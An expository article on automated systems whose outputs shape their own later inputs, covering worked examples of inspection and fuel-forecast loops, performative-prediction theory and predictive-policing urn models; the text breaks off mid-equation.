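# Automated systems whose outputs create their own future inputs, and how to detect the loop

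## What it means for an automated system to feed itself

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change its later inputs. Many automated decision systems are part of such loops. A bank uses a risk score to decide who gets a loan, then learns about repayment only from the people it lent to. Police send patrols where a forecast predicts crime, and officers record crime where they patrol. A news recommender selects the articles a person sees, then uses that person's clicks to infer their taste. Because the system helped produce the data in each case, an analyst who treats that data as a neutral picture of the world can misjudge both the world and the system.

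### An inspection office over three months

Suppose a city has two districts, East and West, and in each district one building in five has a code violation. The inspection office can make 100 visits a month. In the first month it makes 50 in each district and, by luck, finds 12 violations in East and 8 in West, where the average would be 10 in each. From then on, a scheduling program divides each month's visits between the districts in proportion to the violations recorded the month before.

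In month one, then, East gets 60 visits and West gets 40. One building in five is in violation, so the inspectors find (on average) 12 violations in East and 8 in West. The program takes in those counts and schedules 60 and 40 again, and month three goes the same way. By now the file holds 48 violations for East and 32 for West, counting the opening month, and a new manager would conclude that East has a problem half as large again as West's. It doesn't. One month's luck got into the schedule, and the schedule has reproduced it ever since. (With fresh luck in the later months the split would wander, and nothing in the rule would pull it back towards even.)

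The office measures violations by counting those on record, the program predicts where violations will turn up, and the office acts on the prediction by sending inspectors. The inspections change either the buildings or the records about them, and the next measurement picks up that change. Removing any of these links breaks the loop. A program that scheduled visits from a fixed list of building ages could be wrong about East for years, but its own visits would not perpetuate the error.

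Small changes to the scheduling rule have large effects. The office could split half its visits evenly and let the program place only the other half. Or, to concentrate on the worst district, it could weight each district by the square of its recorded violations. With later random variation averaged out, East's visits out of 100 would be as follows.

| Scheduling rule | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
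|---|---|---|---|
| Half split evenly, half by records | 55 | 52.5 | 51.25 |
| All by records | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| All by the square of records | 69 | 84 | 96 |

### Gain

These rows differ in the gain of the loop, which is how much further output one extra unit of output causes on the next pass. If one visit moves from West to East, the inspectors record 0.2 more violations in East and 0.2 fewer in West, out of about 20, so East's share of the records rises by one percentage point. The rule that goes entirely by records then adds one visit to East the next month, a gain of 1. The half-and-half rule adds half a visit, a gain of 0.5. Squaring the records gives a gain of about 2 while the districts are still near an even split.

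At a gain of 0.5, one extra action leads to half an action on the next pass, a quarter on the one after, and so on:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

If each action triggers an average of *g* further actions, where the gain *g* is between 0 and 1, one extra action leads to a total of 1 / (1 − *g*) actions, including itself. The total is 2 at a gain of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95. When the gain is close to 1, a small error in estimating it therefore causes a large error in estimating how many actions the loop adds.

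At a gain of 1.1, each term is bigger than the last. The total passes 18 after ten further rounds and 1,280 after fifty, and it grows without limit. Real systems do have limits. The office has only 100 visits to give, so under the squared rule East's allotment climbs towards 100 and stops there. This is a runaway loop, which keeps moving the system in one direction until it meets an outside limit, whatever the underlying facts, so the 96 visits East receives in month three carry no information about its buildings.

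Gain can also be negative, so that more output now means less on the next pass. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on models whose deployment changes the data they meet, give the example of a navigation system after a concert. It names the fastest road out, many drivers take that road, and the road jams. If drivers then follow an updated forecast to another road, the jam moves with them. With a gain of −0.5 these swings shrink and traffic settles. Below −1 each correction overshoots by more than the last one did. (For models retrained on data they have influenced, the conditions for settling take more mathematics than this.)

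### Three routes back to the input

The buildings in the invented city never changed. Acting on the system's output changed only what inspectors observed and wrote down, so the output returned to the system through the records.

The route through the world is different because it changes the conditions being measured. Owners in East who expect a visit might repair their stairwells, so true violations fall where inspectors go. Or fines might use up the money that owners would have spent on repairs, so true violations rise. Either way, the next measurement can be perfectly accurate even though the office helped create the conditions it describes.

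In the third route, the programme's output is used to justify its size. At the end of the year the director reports 240 violations. The council is alarmed and doubles the number of visits, and the next report has 480. One building in five is still in violation, as before; the count doubled because the office made twice as many visits. If the count had fallen, the director could have credited deterrence. This route doesn't require a predictive model, and cleaner data would not close it, because the error is treating the volume of output as proof that the programme is needed or works.

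One system may use all of these routes at once, and they can have opposite effects. For example, inspections might reduce true violations in East while inflating East's share of the file. Distinguishing the routes matters because their remedies differ. Visits to randomly chosen buildings would expose the records route fairly soon, since both districts would show a rate of one in five. If fines had made East worse, the same visits would confirm that East was worse but not show why. For the justification route, the council would have to look at a different number, such as violations per visit.

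### Predictions that make or unmake themselves

A self-fulfilling prediction makes its own outcome more likely, and a self-defeating prediction makes it less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates both with hospital examples. In the first, a model forecasts that a patient will probably die, so clinicians withdraw life-saving treatment and move to supportive care, and the patient dies. In the second, a model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted soon after discharge, so staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The first forecast is counted as correct although it contributed to the death, and the second is counted as wrong because it prevented the readmission. Sometimes the self-defeating effect is intended. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that schools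 can help them do so. If such a model were judged by how often its warnings came true, its score would fall as the schools helped more of those pupils graduate.

The idea long predates machine learning. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) told a parable of a solvent bank that fails because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads to behaviour that makes the belief come true. Whoever spread the rumour can then cite the bank's collapse as evidence that the rumour was true all along, and this is the part of the account most relevant to automated systems. Merton called the result a "reign of error", and mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

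Requiring the belief to be false at the outset causes trouble when there was no settled fact for it to contradict. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, drops the requirement and asks instead whether a different belief would have produced a different reality. Biggs also requires that reality come to match the belief, and that somebody involved mistake the order of cause and effect. By that standard, the invented inspection office has no self-fulfilling prophecy about buildings, since East never gets worse. The forecast of *recorded* violations does fulfil itself. A lot of confusion about these systems comes from treating the two forecasts as the same, and a vendor who reports that a forecast "came true" should have to specify whether it predicted the condition of buildings or the number of recorded violations.

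*Blowback* refers to a more violent kind of return. Literally, it is the escape of gases to the rear when someone fires a weapon, according to the Collins English Dictionary. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson, in remarks that Norouzi (2010) collected in *Chalmers Johnson Talks "Blowback"*, traced the figurative sense to a CIA report of March 1954 on the overthrow of the Iranian prime minister Mohammad Mossadegh. The National Security Archive (2000) describes that report as a 200-page after-action history by Donald Wilber, one of the operation's chief planners. It remained secret until *The New York Times* disclosed it in 2000. The word has also been applied to information. In a 1977 *New York Times* story quoted in Wiktionary's *blowback* entry, retired CIA officers acknowledged the "domestic blowback" of the agency's own propaganda, after American newspapers had picked up bogus accounts.

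Johnson argued that retaliation becomes part of a loop because the original operation was secret. The public cannot connect the attack to anything its government did, so it lashes out, and this begins "another cycle of blowback". This is the mistaken order of cause and effect that Biggs describes. Biggs also lists a close relative, "reactive conflict", in which one side attacks another that it believes to be aggressive and the other side fights back. For feedback loops, the useful sense of blowback is therefore narrow. It means harm to an actor that its own earlier action provoked, in this case hostility that invites further force. American bombing in Vietnam fits this sense closely, because it was guided by a security score that the bombing itself lowered.

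### A classification by what the decision changes

*A Classification of Feedback Loops* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) offers a finer division than these three routes, checked against 24 papers on the subject. It represents a decision system as a sequence of components. A person enters from the population, has real characteristics, shows measurable features, experiences an outcome, and faces a decision informed by a trained model. A loop's type depends on which component the decision affects.

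| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up to be judged | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | What people are really like | Recommended articles shift a reader's opinion |
| Feature | What the system measures about them | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns about the skills only of those it hired |
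| Outcome | The result the model tries to predict | A high interest rate makes default more likely |

The paper also describes an adversarial form of some of these loops, in which people respond strategically. In one example, an inspector cannot cover every site, and incidents fall at the inspected sites but rise at the others. Lending can contain all five types of loop at once. The feature and model loops mostly correspond to the route through the records, and the other three to the route through the world. The scheme omits the justification route because its diagram ends at the decision and does not include anyone who decides whether the programme should grow.

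Pagan and colleagues also caution against sorting loops into "positive" and "negative", partly because many writers use those words to mean good and bad. They prefer to ask whether the system settles, and where. This seems right, but they go too far when they write that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems. The half-and-half inspection rule is a linear system with positive feedback, and it settles because its gain is below 1.

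Their simulations show why where a loop acts matters as much as whether one exists. They modelled a platform with 1,000 users in two groups, the second less interested in a particular item. Users who were not recommended the item left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. The second group shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed there. In another run, both groups were equally interested, but the system began by underestimating the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from zero to one. New clicks kept correcting the estimate, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared. Both runs followed rules chosen for the simulation, so they don't show how often real platforms behave in either way. They do show that a loop can correct an error, and that a system can settle into a bad state instead of getting worse indefinitely.

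### Why correlation is not enough

In a second city, East really is worse. There, 24 percent of East's buildings are in violation and 16 percent of West's, and the office makes 50 visits to each district every month whatever the records contain. Inspectors find 12 violations in East and 8 in West every month, the same counts as in the first city. In both cities this month's count predicts next month's very well, but the gain is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If the office sends one extra inspector to East, the first city will go on sending one extra every month, while in the second the effect is over by the next schedule.

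An auditor with the visit counts could tell these two cities apart, since 12 violations from 60 visits is a lower rate than 12 from 50. But this works only because the example is simple. If inspectors start with buildings that have a history of violations, or if fines change how owners maintain their property, violations per visit will change as well. And if an office never logged the visits that found nothing, the auditor can't calculate a rate.

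Whether a system feeds itself is a causal question about what tomorrow's output would have been if today's had been different. Biggs gives the example of a teacher who expects a pupil to excel. The expectation may have led to better teaching and so to better marks, or the pupil may simply have been able and the teacher noticed. The people involved usually can't tell which, and they have good reason to assume the second explanation because it is often true. Separating the two requires changing the expectation without changing the pupil's ability, so researchers have picked pupils at random and told teachers that those pupils had special promise. Biggs regards the results of such experiments as a lower bound, since people who suspect a trick never fully accept the belief. Automated systems are easier to test in this respect because an operator can override the output in randomly chosen cases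 without having to convince anyone. But once a doctor or a caseworker acts on the score, the effect again depends partly on what people believe.

Where nobody can experiment, a change in the action may still help reveal a loop. Merton's main case was the exclusion of Black workers from American labour unions by white members who called them strikebreakers. Shut out of union jobs, many Black workers did take work from employers whose staff were on strike, which the white members took as proof that they had been right. Merton's evidence that the exclusion came first was that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers. This is much stronger evidence than the fact that exclusion and strikebreaking go together, which both sides could have accepted. It isn't conclusive, because the industries that opened their unions may have differed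 in other ways.

Trends are no more reliable than correlations for detecting a loop. If a hospital's patients change from year to year, the cause may be an ageing population or a triage model that alters who arrives and when. Fybish and Susnjak use these as examples of external and model-caused change, and a hospital could easily have both. A flat trend doesn't rule out a loop, because a loop with a gain of 0.5 that has already settled leaves no trend. A missing correlation can also mislead. If follow-up care works well enough, patients with high readmission scores will return no more often than anyone else, and the score will look worthless because the staff acted on it.

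## The theory of predictions that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and therefore the outcome it predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the field that now treats this problem mathematically. It begins with Morgenstern's argument and the reply to it, which came nearly thirty years later.

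In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast *y* of a candidate's vote share, and *R*(*y*) is the share the candidate gets after voters react. If *R* is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere from 0 to 100 percent, and at that point *R*(*y*) = *y*. A pollster who publishes that value will be right even after voters react. This proves that such a forecast exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it or guarantee that the outcome is desirable.

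Machine learning researchers mostly ignored the issue until 2020, when Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt set out a framework for *performative prediction*, where deploying a model changes the data it later receives.

### A forecast with an effect of its own

Suppose a city publishes a weekly forecast *f* of how many thousand households will stockpile fuel. High forecasts alarm people, so the average number of households that stockpile is 10 + *e* × *f* thousand, where *e* measures how strongly they react to the forecast.

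In the general framework, a model is a list of parameters θ. The *distribution map* D assigns to each model the distribution of data, D(θ), that appears once somebody deploys it. A loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point *z*. The model's *performative risk* is then

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over data *z* drawn from D(θ)

The model appears twice in this formula because it affects both the loss and the data. In ordinary machine learning it appears only in the loss, because the data don't depend on the model.

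Most organisations deal with shifting data by retraining. They collect data under the current model, fit the best model for those data, deploy it and repeat. If the city measures its loss by squared error, (*z* − *f*)², the best forecast for any week's data is that week's average, so retraining replaces a forecast *f* with 10 + *ef*. With *e* = 0.5 and a first forecast of zero, the next forecasts are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they continue towards 20. Retraining would not change a forecast of 20, because that forecast leads 20 thousand households to stockpile.

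The forecast of 20 has *performative stability*, which means that retraining the model on the data it induced returns the same model. A model has *performative optimality*, a different property, if no other model would do better on the data it induced than this model does on its own. If forecasts are judged only by squared error, and the scatter around the average doesn't depend on the forecast, 20 is also optimal.

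### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if three constants are in the right proportion. The first, ε, is the *sensitivity* of the data. If two models differ by one unit, the data distributions they induce differ by at most ε units of earth mover's distance. This is the least average distance one would have to shift the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. The second, β, is the *smoothness* of the loss. Shifting a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss with respect to the model by at most β. The third, γ, is the loss's *strong convexity*. The loss curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature γ, so it has a single lowest point, and the sharper the curve, the less a given change in slope moves that point.

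The core of the proof is to follow one unit of change round the loop. Move the model by one unit and the data move by at most ε. The slope of the loss then changes by at most εβ, and the best model moves by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and

distance to the stable model after *k* rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × starting distance

So the ratio is an upper bound on the gain of the retraining loop. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the ratio equals ε, which in the fuel example is *e*. With *e* = 0.5, the forecast starts 20 away from the value it settles at, and each retraining halves that distance, to 10, 5 and then 2.5.

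The bound covers the worst case, so a loop that breaks the condition may still settle. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that dropping any one of the three assumptions removes the guarantee, and the loss of a typical neural network is not convex in its parameters. For most large models, the theorem therefore helps identify what matters but does not guarantee that the loop will settle.

### When it doesn't settle

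With *e* = 1.1, the city's forecasts run 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4, and keep growing. A stable forecast still exists mathematically, at −100, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it, and no city can have −100 thousand households. If this city has 100 thousand households, the forecasts stop growing at the eighth retraining, when every household goes to the pumps. This is a runaway loop, but once the forecast and the outcome are both 100, further retraining doesn't change the model.

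One fix that follows from the formula is to raise γ by penalising large forecasts. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that this can eliminate desirable equilibria. This happens in the fuel example, where adding 0.5*f*² to the loss makes retraining settle at a forecast of 25 thousand households, a third below the 37.5 thousand that will stockpile.

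Jumps in the response cause another kind of failure, and even a small jump breaks the sensitivity condition. Suppose a school helps any pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is 70 percent or less, and that pupils of a certain type graduate 80 percent of the time with help and 60 percent without it. If the school forecasts 60 percent, it helps these pupils, and 80 percent graduate. It then retrains, forecasts 80 percent, and withdraws the help, so 60 percent graduate. Retraining alternates between these two forecasts forever. No single forecast is stable, because none matches the graduation rate it produces. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that such cutoffs are common in education and medicine.

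When a model has many parameters, a stable model can exist but be impractical to compute. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once εβ/γ rises slightly above 1, by a margin that depends on how exact the answer must be, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which researchers don't expect any algorithm to do efficiently. The result holds even when the loss is squared error and the data shift linearly with the model, provided the parameters must stay within bounds. Replacing plain retraining with a cleverer algorithm would therefore not, in general, solve the problem.

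Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by pursuing a weaker goal, a stable *mixture* of models instead of a single stable model. If the school retrains on all its past records instead of only the latest year's, its forecasts go 60, 80, 70, 73.3, 70, 72, and approach 70. A fixed forecast of 70 would have missed by 10 every year. The school's average error is larger, but the gap shrinks towards zero as the record grows. Their theorem covers any learner with *no regret*, meaning that its average loss exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the record grows. Picking at random among all the models such a learner has deployed gives a mixture that is stable to within that same amount. Gradient descent on a convex loss has no regret, and neither does retraining on all past data with a strongly convex loss. The theorem makes no assumptions about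 the distribution map.

This is a big advance on the 2020 result, though it guarantees less than it may seem to. In the school example, the forecast settles near 70 while the help still comes and goes from year to year, so a pupil's chances depend on when they enrolled. Farina and Perdomo also write that their result explains why common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops. That is right if "runaway" means that a learner never stops revising its model, but not if it means that outcomes move to an extreme. With *e* = 1.1, the theorem still holds, yet a city that retrains on all its past data climbs towards 100, where everyone is at the pumps. It only gets there more slowly, with the forecast taking more than 200 rounds to pass 80, compared with seven when the city retrains on the latest week.

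### An accurate forecast can be the worse one

Go back to *e* = 0.5 and suppose that each thousand households who stockpile cost the city 2, in queues and empty filling stations. The loss is now (*z* − *f*)² + 2*z*. Leaving out the random scatter, which is the same in every row, the totals are:

| Published forecast | Average outcome | Squared average error | Social cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
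| 16 | 18 | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| 18 | 19 | 1 | 38 | 39 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 22 | 21 | 1 | 42 | 43 |

The stable forecast, 20, has no average error and costs 40. A forecast of 18 is too low by one every week but costs 39, the lowest the city can achieve. Retraining will never settle on 18, because once a week's data are in, the social cost is the same whatever the forecast, so retraining reduces only the error. Starting from 18, it would move to 19, then 19.5, and back towards 20.

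Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the effect of changing a model into *learning*, which is fitting the current data better, and *steering*, which is moving the data somewhere more favourable. Changing the forecast from 20 to 18 would raise the loss from 40 to 44 on the data that a forecast of 20 produces, so the learning effect is 4 points worse. Steering then lowers the loss by 5, to 39, because fewer households stockpile and the outcome comes closer to the forecast.

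Whether steering is welcome depends on who does it. A fuel retailer that *earned* 2 for every thousand households would minimise its own loss by publishing 22. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi, whose work Fybish and Susnjak summarise, distinguishes an "appraisal" view, which accepts that such effects may be good, from a "mitigation" view, which holds that modellers should anticipate and counteract them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the appraisal view may let values shape a model until nobody trusts it, and the mitigation view may give up real benefits. The city's forecast of 18 raises the problem of trust, since the city knows the forecast is false and it works only while households believe it.

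The gap between stable and optimal can be far larger than 1 in 40. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives cases in which the only stable model is the worst possible one. In a version with simple numbers, the model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, every data point lands at 0.75θ, and the loss is −θ*z* + θ²/2, where *z* is the data point. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model converges to zero. But the performative risk is −θ²/4, which is highest at zero. Each round therefore improves the fit to the latest data but raises the performative risk, which goes from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 over the first two rounds if θ starts at 1.

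That example meets the convergence condition, with a ratio of 0.75. Miller and colleagues found a second threshold, for optimality. The performative risk is convex whenever ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, given a further assumption about how the data from intermediate models compare with a blend of the data from the models on either side. When the risk is convex, a search that always moves downhill will reach the optimum. Between the two thresholds, retraining is sure to converge, but possibly to the worst model available. For some simple kinds of response, such as data that shift in proportion to the parameters, the risk can be convex however strong the effect.

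### Why accuracy and calm can't rule out a loop

In a hypothetical second city, 20 thousand households stockpile each week regardless of the forecast. Its model also settles on a forecast of 20 thousand, with no average error, and retraining changes nothing. Once both models have settled, the two cities' logs are indistinguishable, though *e* is 0.5 in the first city and zero in the second. A monitoring team that checks accuracy and watches for drift would pass both models.

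Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an auditor can confirm that a model is stable by retraining on current data and checking whether the same model comes back. To confirm that the model is optimal, the auditor would need to know how every other model would perform on the data it would induce, and current data don't include that information.

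Publishing a different forecast would show which city is which. A forecast of 22 thousand would bring out 21 thousand households in the first city and 20 thousand in the second. Randomised tests apply this idea with proper controls. Old records may also help. The first city's early forecasts of 0, 10 and 15 thousand led to outcomes of 10, 15 and 17.5 thousand, which lie on a line with slope 0.5. An analyst could read *e* from these points if nothing else affected fuel buying in those weeks, but that is a lot to assume without an experiment. Records that start after the loop has settled can't be used this way.

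### Effects on one person, and effects that accumulate

The distribution map describes a whole population at once, which makes it general but hard to learn. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study a narrower case. In *outcome performativity*, a prediction about a person can change that person's outcome but not the features the model used. For example, an early-warning score may affect whether a pupil graduates, but not the test results already on file.

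This replaces the distribution map with a simpler object, *p*\*(*x*, *ŷ*), the probability of the outcome for someone with features *x* who receives the decision *ŷ*. Anyone who knew *p*\* could work out the best decision for each person under any loss function. For the pupils in the school example, *p*\* has just two values, 80 percent with help and 60 percent without. Kim and Perdomo don't assume that anyone can learn *p*\*, and they are right not to here, because a school that always helps pupils below the cutoff never sees how they would have done without help. The simplification also leaves out many effects, including changes to people's features, as when a borrower rearranges their finances to get a better credit score, and changes to who is left to predict, as when a user gives up on a service.

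Another limitation of the original framework is that it assumes deploying a given model always produces the same data, whatever came before. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the population's response depend on its current state as well as on the model. In one of the paper's cases, some groups get information and resources faster than others and so adapt sooner to a new model. The paper gives conditions under which retraining still converges to a point near an optimal model.

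A loop is harder to detect when the outcome depends partly on its own past level. Suppose that each week the fuel-buying average moves only a fifth of the way from its old level towards 10 + 0.5*f*. Starting from an average of 10, the forecasts go 10, 11, 11.9, 12.7. They still approach 20, but the remaining distance shrinks by a tenth each week instead of by half, and the forecast is never off by more than 1. Raising the forecast by one unit for one week would raise the outcome by 0.1. Keeping it one unit higher would eventually raise the outcome by 0.5, so the one-week test misses four-fifths of the effect.

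Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to systems with any kind of memory, again without assumptions about the response. They also describe a recent framework by Lee and Zrnic (2026) in which the data are partly a reaction to the model and partly the result of outside influence, which is closer to what most institutions face. But with memory, the theorem guarantees only that in the long run no fixed model would have done noticeably better on the data that actually arrived, and a different model would have led to different data.

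### How errors travel from one round to the next

Everything so far has assumed that the modeller sees the whole distribution. In practice they see only a sample, and sampling error in one round changes the data in the next. A lender who overestimates default risk this quarter sets higher interest rates, and careful borrowers may go elsewhere, so next quarter's sample really is riskier.

Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, work out what this does to confidence intervals. For a model with one parameter their result reduces to

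variance next round = gain² × variance this round + fresh sampling variance

Once the loop has settled, the variance is therefore 1/(1 − gain²) times the estimate from a single sample. At a gain of 0.5, a correct interval is about 15 percent wider than one based on that estimate, and at 0.9 it is 2.3 times as wide. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li and colleagues, 2025) had earlier developed the approach for full retraining. Gao and colleagues extend it to retraining by gradient steps and apply it to language models.

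They tested the method in simulations with 10,000 repetitions each and measured how often a nominal 95 percent interval contained the stable model. Their lending market is like the one just described, in versions with weak and strong feedback. The school setting uses a simulator fitted to data from a study of interventions that encourage pupils to see ability as something they can develop.

| Setting | Gain near the stable point | Fit once, ignore feedback | Retrain, ignore inherited error | Retrain, full method |
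|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, weak feedback | 0.008 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| School support | 0.13 | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Language-model routing | 0.07 | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

Fitting only once causes most of the loss of coverage. The resulting interval is valid for the first retrained model, but the loop settles on a different model, and under strong feedback the interval almost never contains the right answer. Ignoring inherited error matters much less, and only where the gain is high. The full method's coverage is slightly above 95 percent because it adds a margin for the remaining distance to the stable model. All of these intervals are meant to locate the stable model, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the stable model is good.

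The language-model test uses a system that generates its own training labels. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, can answer in a fast mode or a slow one, and a router decides which to use for each question. The router draws five candidate answers, a fixed scoring rule selects the best, and the mode that produced it becomes the label for the router's next round of training. A mode that the router rarely chooses has few chances to win, so the router's choices influence its later training. The influence was mild in this setting. Use of the slow mode rose from 50 percent to 53 percent, mainly on mathematics problems, and the average score rose from 0.483 to 0.500. The experiment is stylised, since the language model stayed frozen and only a router with five input features was trained. It shows that the mathematics applies to self-training systems, but leaves open how large the gain is when a model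 trains all of its weights on its own output.

### The objection that nobody knows the map

Almost every result above depends on the distribution map D, which modellers are not given in practice. The convergence theorem requires ε, and finding the optimum requires the whole response, but an institution typically knows neither. In a statistics blog post, *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, Jessica (2021) asked the more practical question of when it is worth a developer's while to estimate how people respond to predictions, if the aim is a better model. Jessica notes that the 2020 paper does not try to answer this.

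One reply is that retraining requires only the data collected after each deployment, not the map, and that Farina and Perdomo's theorem guarantees some kind of stability even if the modeller doesn't know ε. I think this reply is right about stability, but stability was not the main difficulty.

 A city that retrains its way to 20 still hasn't found 18.

Another reply is to learn the map by deploying models. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method that deploys a range of models to estimate how the data respond, then chooses the model that does best under that estimate. The fuel city could do this with two forecasts. Publishing 0 brings out 10 thousand households on average and publishing 10 brings out 15 thousand, so a straight line through those points gives the whole response, and the optimum of 18 follows. But if the response isn't a straight line, for example because people ignore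 forecasts below 15 and panic above it, the city will compute the wrong optimum. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also describe search methods that assume only a limit on sensitivity. These still require deploying models on real people, but each deployment yields a full dataset rather than just a score, so the modeller can rule out some models without trying them.

Gao and colleagues estimate the gain without estimating the whole map. They deploy slightly altered versions alongside the current model, compare the data that come back, and estimate how far the next retrained model would move in response. They also use this estimate to correct their confidence intervals. In the strong-feedback lending market, the typical error was 0.03 on a true value of 0.57, which is accurate enough to act on. With weak feedback, it was 0.006 on a true value of 0.008, which is accurate enough to show that the gain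 is small but not to measure it precisely.

This is probably the most useful of the replies for an institution that wants to know whether it is in a loop, because it measures the loop directly and doesn't require a theory of how people behave. But it measures the gain only near the model already in use. In the school with the 70 percent cutoff, raising a forecast from 60 to 61 changes nothing, since the pupil gets help either way. The estimated gain would be zero, and the school would have no warning of the jump at 70.

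## Predictive policing in models, simulations and police data

Much of the research on feedback loops in policing concerns one product. PredPol, which a company of the same name has sold to American police departments since 2012, divides a city into boxes 500 feet on a side, scores each box every shift, and sends officers a map of the boxes with the highest scores. Its published formula uses only the type, place and time of past crimes:

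risk in a box = μ + the sum, over past crimes there, of θω·e^(−ωt)

Here μ is the box's background rate and *t* is the time since each crime. The formula comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Each crime raises the score at once, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. Over all future time, that increase adds up to θ expected further crimes, so the formula has a built-in gain of θ. But if a patrol goes back to a box because of last week's offence and records another, the second record looks exactly like a crime triggered by the first.

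How often that happens depends on how crimes enter police data. *Discovered incidents* are those that officers find when sent to look, such as drug possession. *Reported incidents* are those that members of the public bring to the police, such as most burglaries. The number of discovered incidents can follow police policy more closely than it follows crime. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites research on New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their enforcement strategy.

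### An urn full of recorded crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a ball for every crime on record, coloured by district. Each morning someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to that ball's district for the day. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. The other district can't gain a ball that day, even if crimes occur there.

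A run might begin like this, with one ball for each district:

| Day | Ball drawn | Crime found? | Balls for A and B | Chance that A gets the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes | 2 and 1 | 67% |
| 2 | A | No | 2 and 1 | 67% |
| 3 | A | Yes | 3 and 1 | 75% |
| 4 | B | No | 3 and 1 | 75% |
| 5 | A | Yes | 4 and 1 | 80% |

Nothing in these five days shows that A has more crime. Suppose the true rates are equal. A's share of the balls will eventually settle at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball each, every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If the records start with 12 crimes in A and 8 in B, A's final share will average 60 percent, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The inspection office that scheduled by last month's records had the same problem, but its split could keep drifting.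 The urn keeps every ball, so each new one changes the shares less, and the effect of early chance lasts.

If a visit to A finds a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to B does so 11 percent of the time, B should get about 52 percent of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets all of them. Visits to B add balls slightly faster, the extra balls lead to more visits, and nothing in the model offsets this.

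But the long run can take a great many visits to reach. If we start from ten balls each and ignore chance, the number of visits needed is as follows.

| True rates in A and B | B's fair share | Visits until B gets 60% | Visits until B gets 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52% | 13,400 | 3.2 trillion |
| 10% and 15% | 60% | 280 | 56,500 |
| 10% and 20% | 67% | 110 | 4,800 |

For one officer making one visit a day, 13,400 visits would take nearly 37 years. The much-quoted example of 10 against 11 percent is therefore correct as a theorem but of little use for predicting any police department's next decade. A larger gap between the rates shortens the wait. Discarding old balls also shortens it, because the urn stays small and each new ball keeps its influence. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation that removed 1 percent of the balls every day, using estimated drug-use rates of 3.69 and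 2.82 incidents a day for two areas of Oakland, California. Over 1,000 days the patrols converged on the first area alone, although a fair split, in proportion to those rates, would have sent it 56.7 percent of patrols.

### Calls from the public

Reported incidents weaken this loop because they arrive from both districts wherever the officer happens to be. Take true rates of 10 and 20 percent and let each kind of record count for half. If A's share of the patrols is *x*, A gains 0.05 + 0.05*x* balls a day on average and B gains 0.2 − 0.1*x*. The split settles where A's share of the new balls equals its share of the patrols:

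(0.05 + 0.05*x*) / (0.25 − 0.05*x*) = *x*

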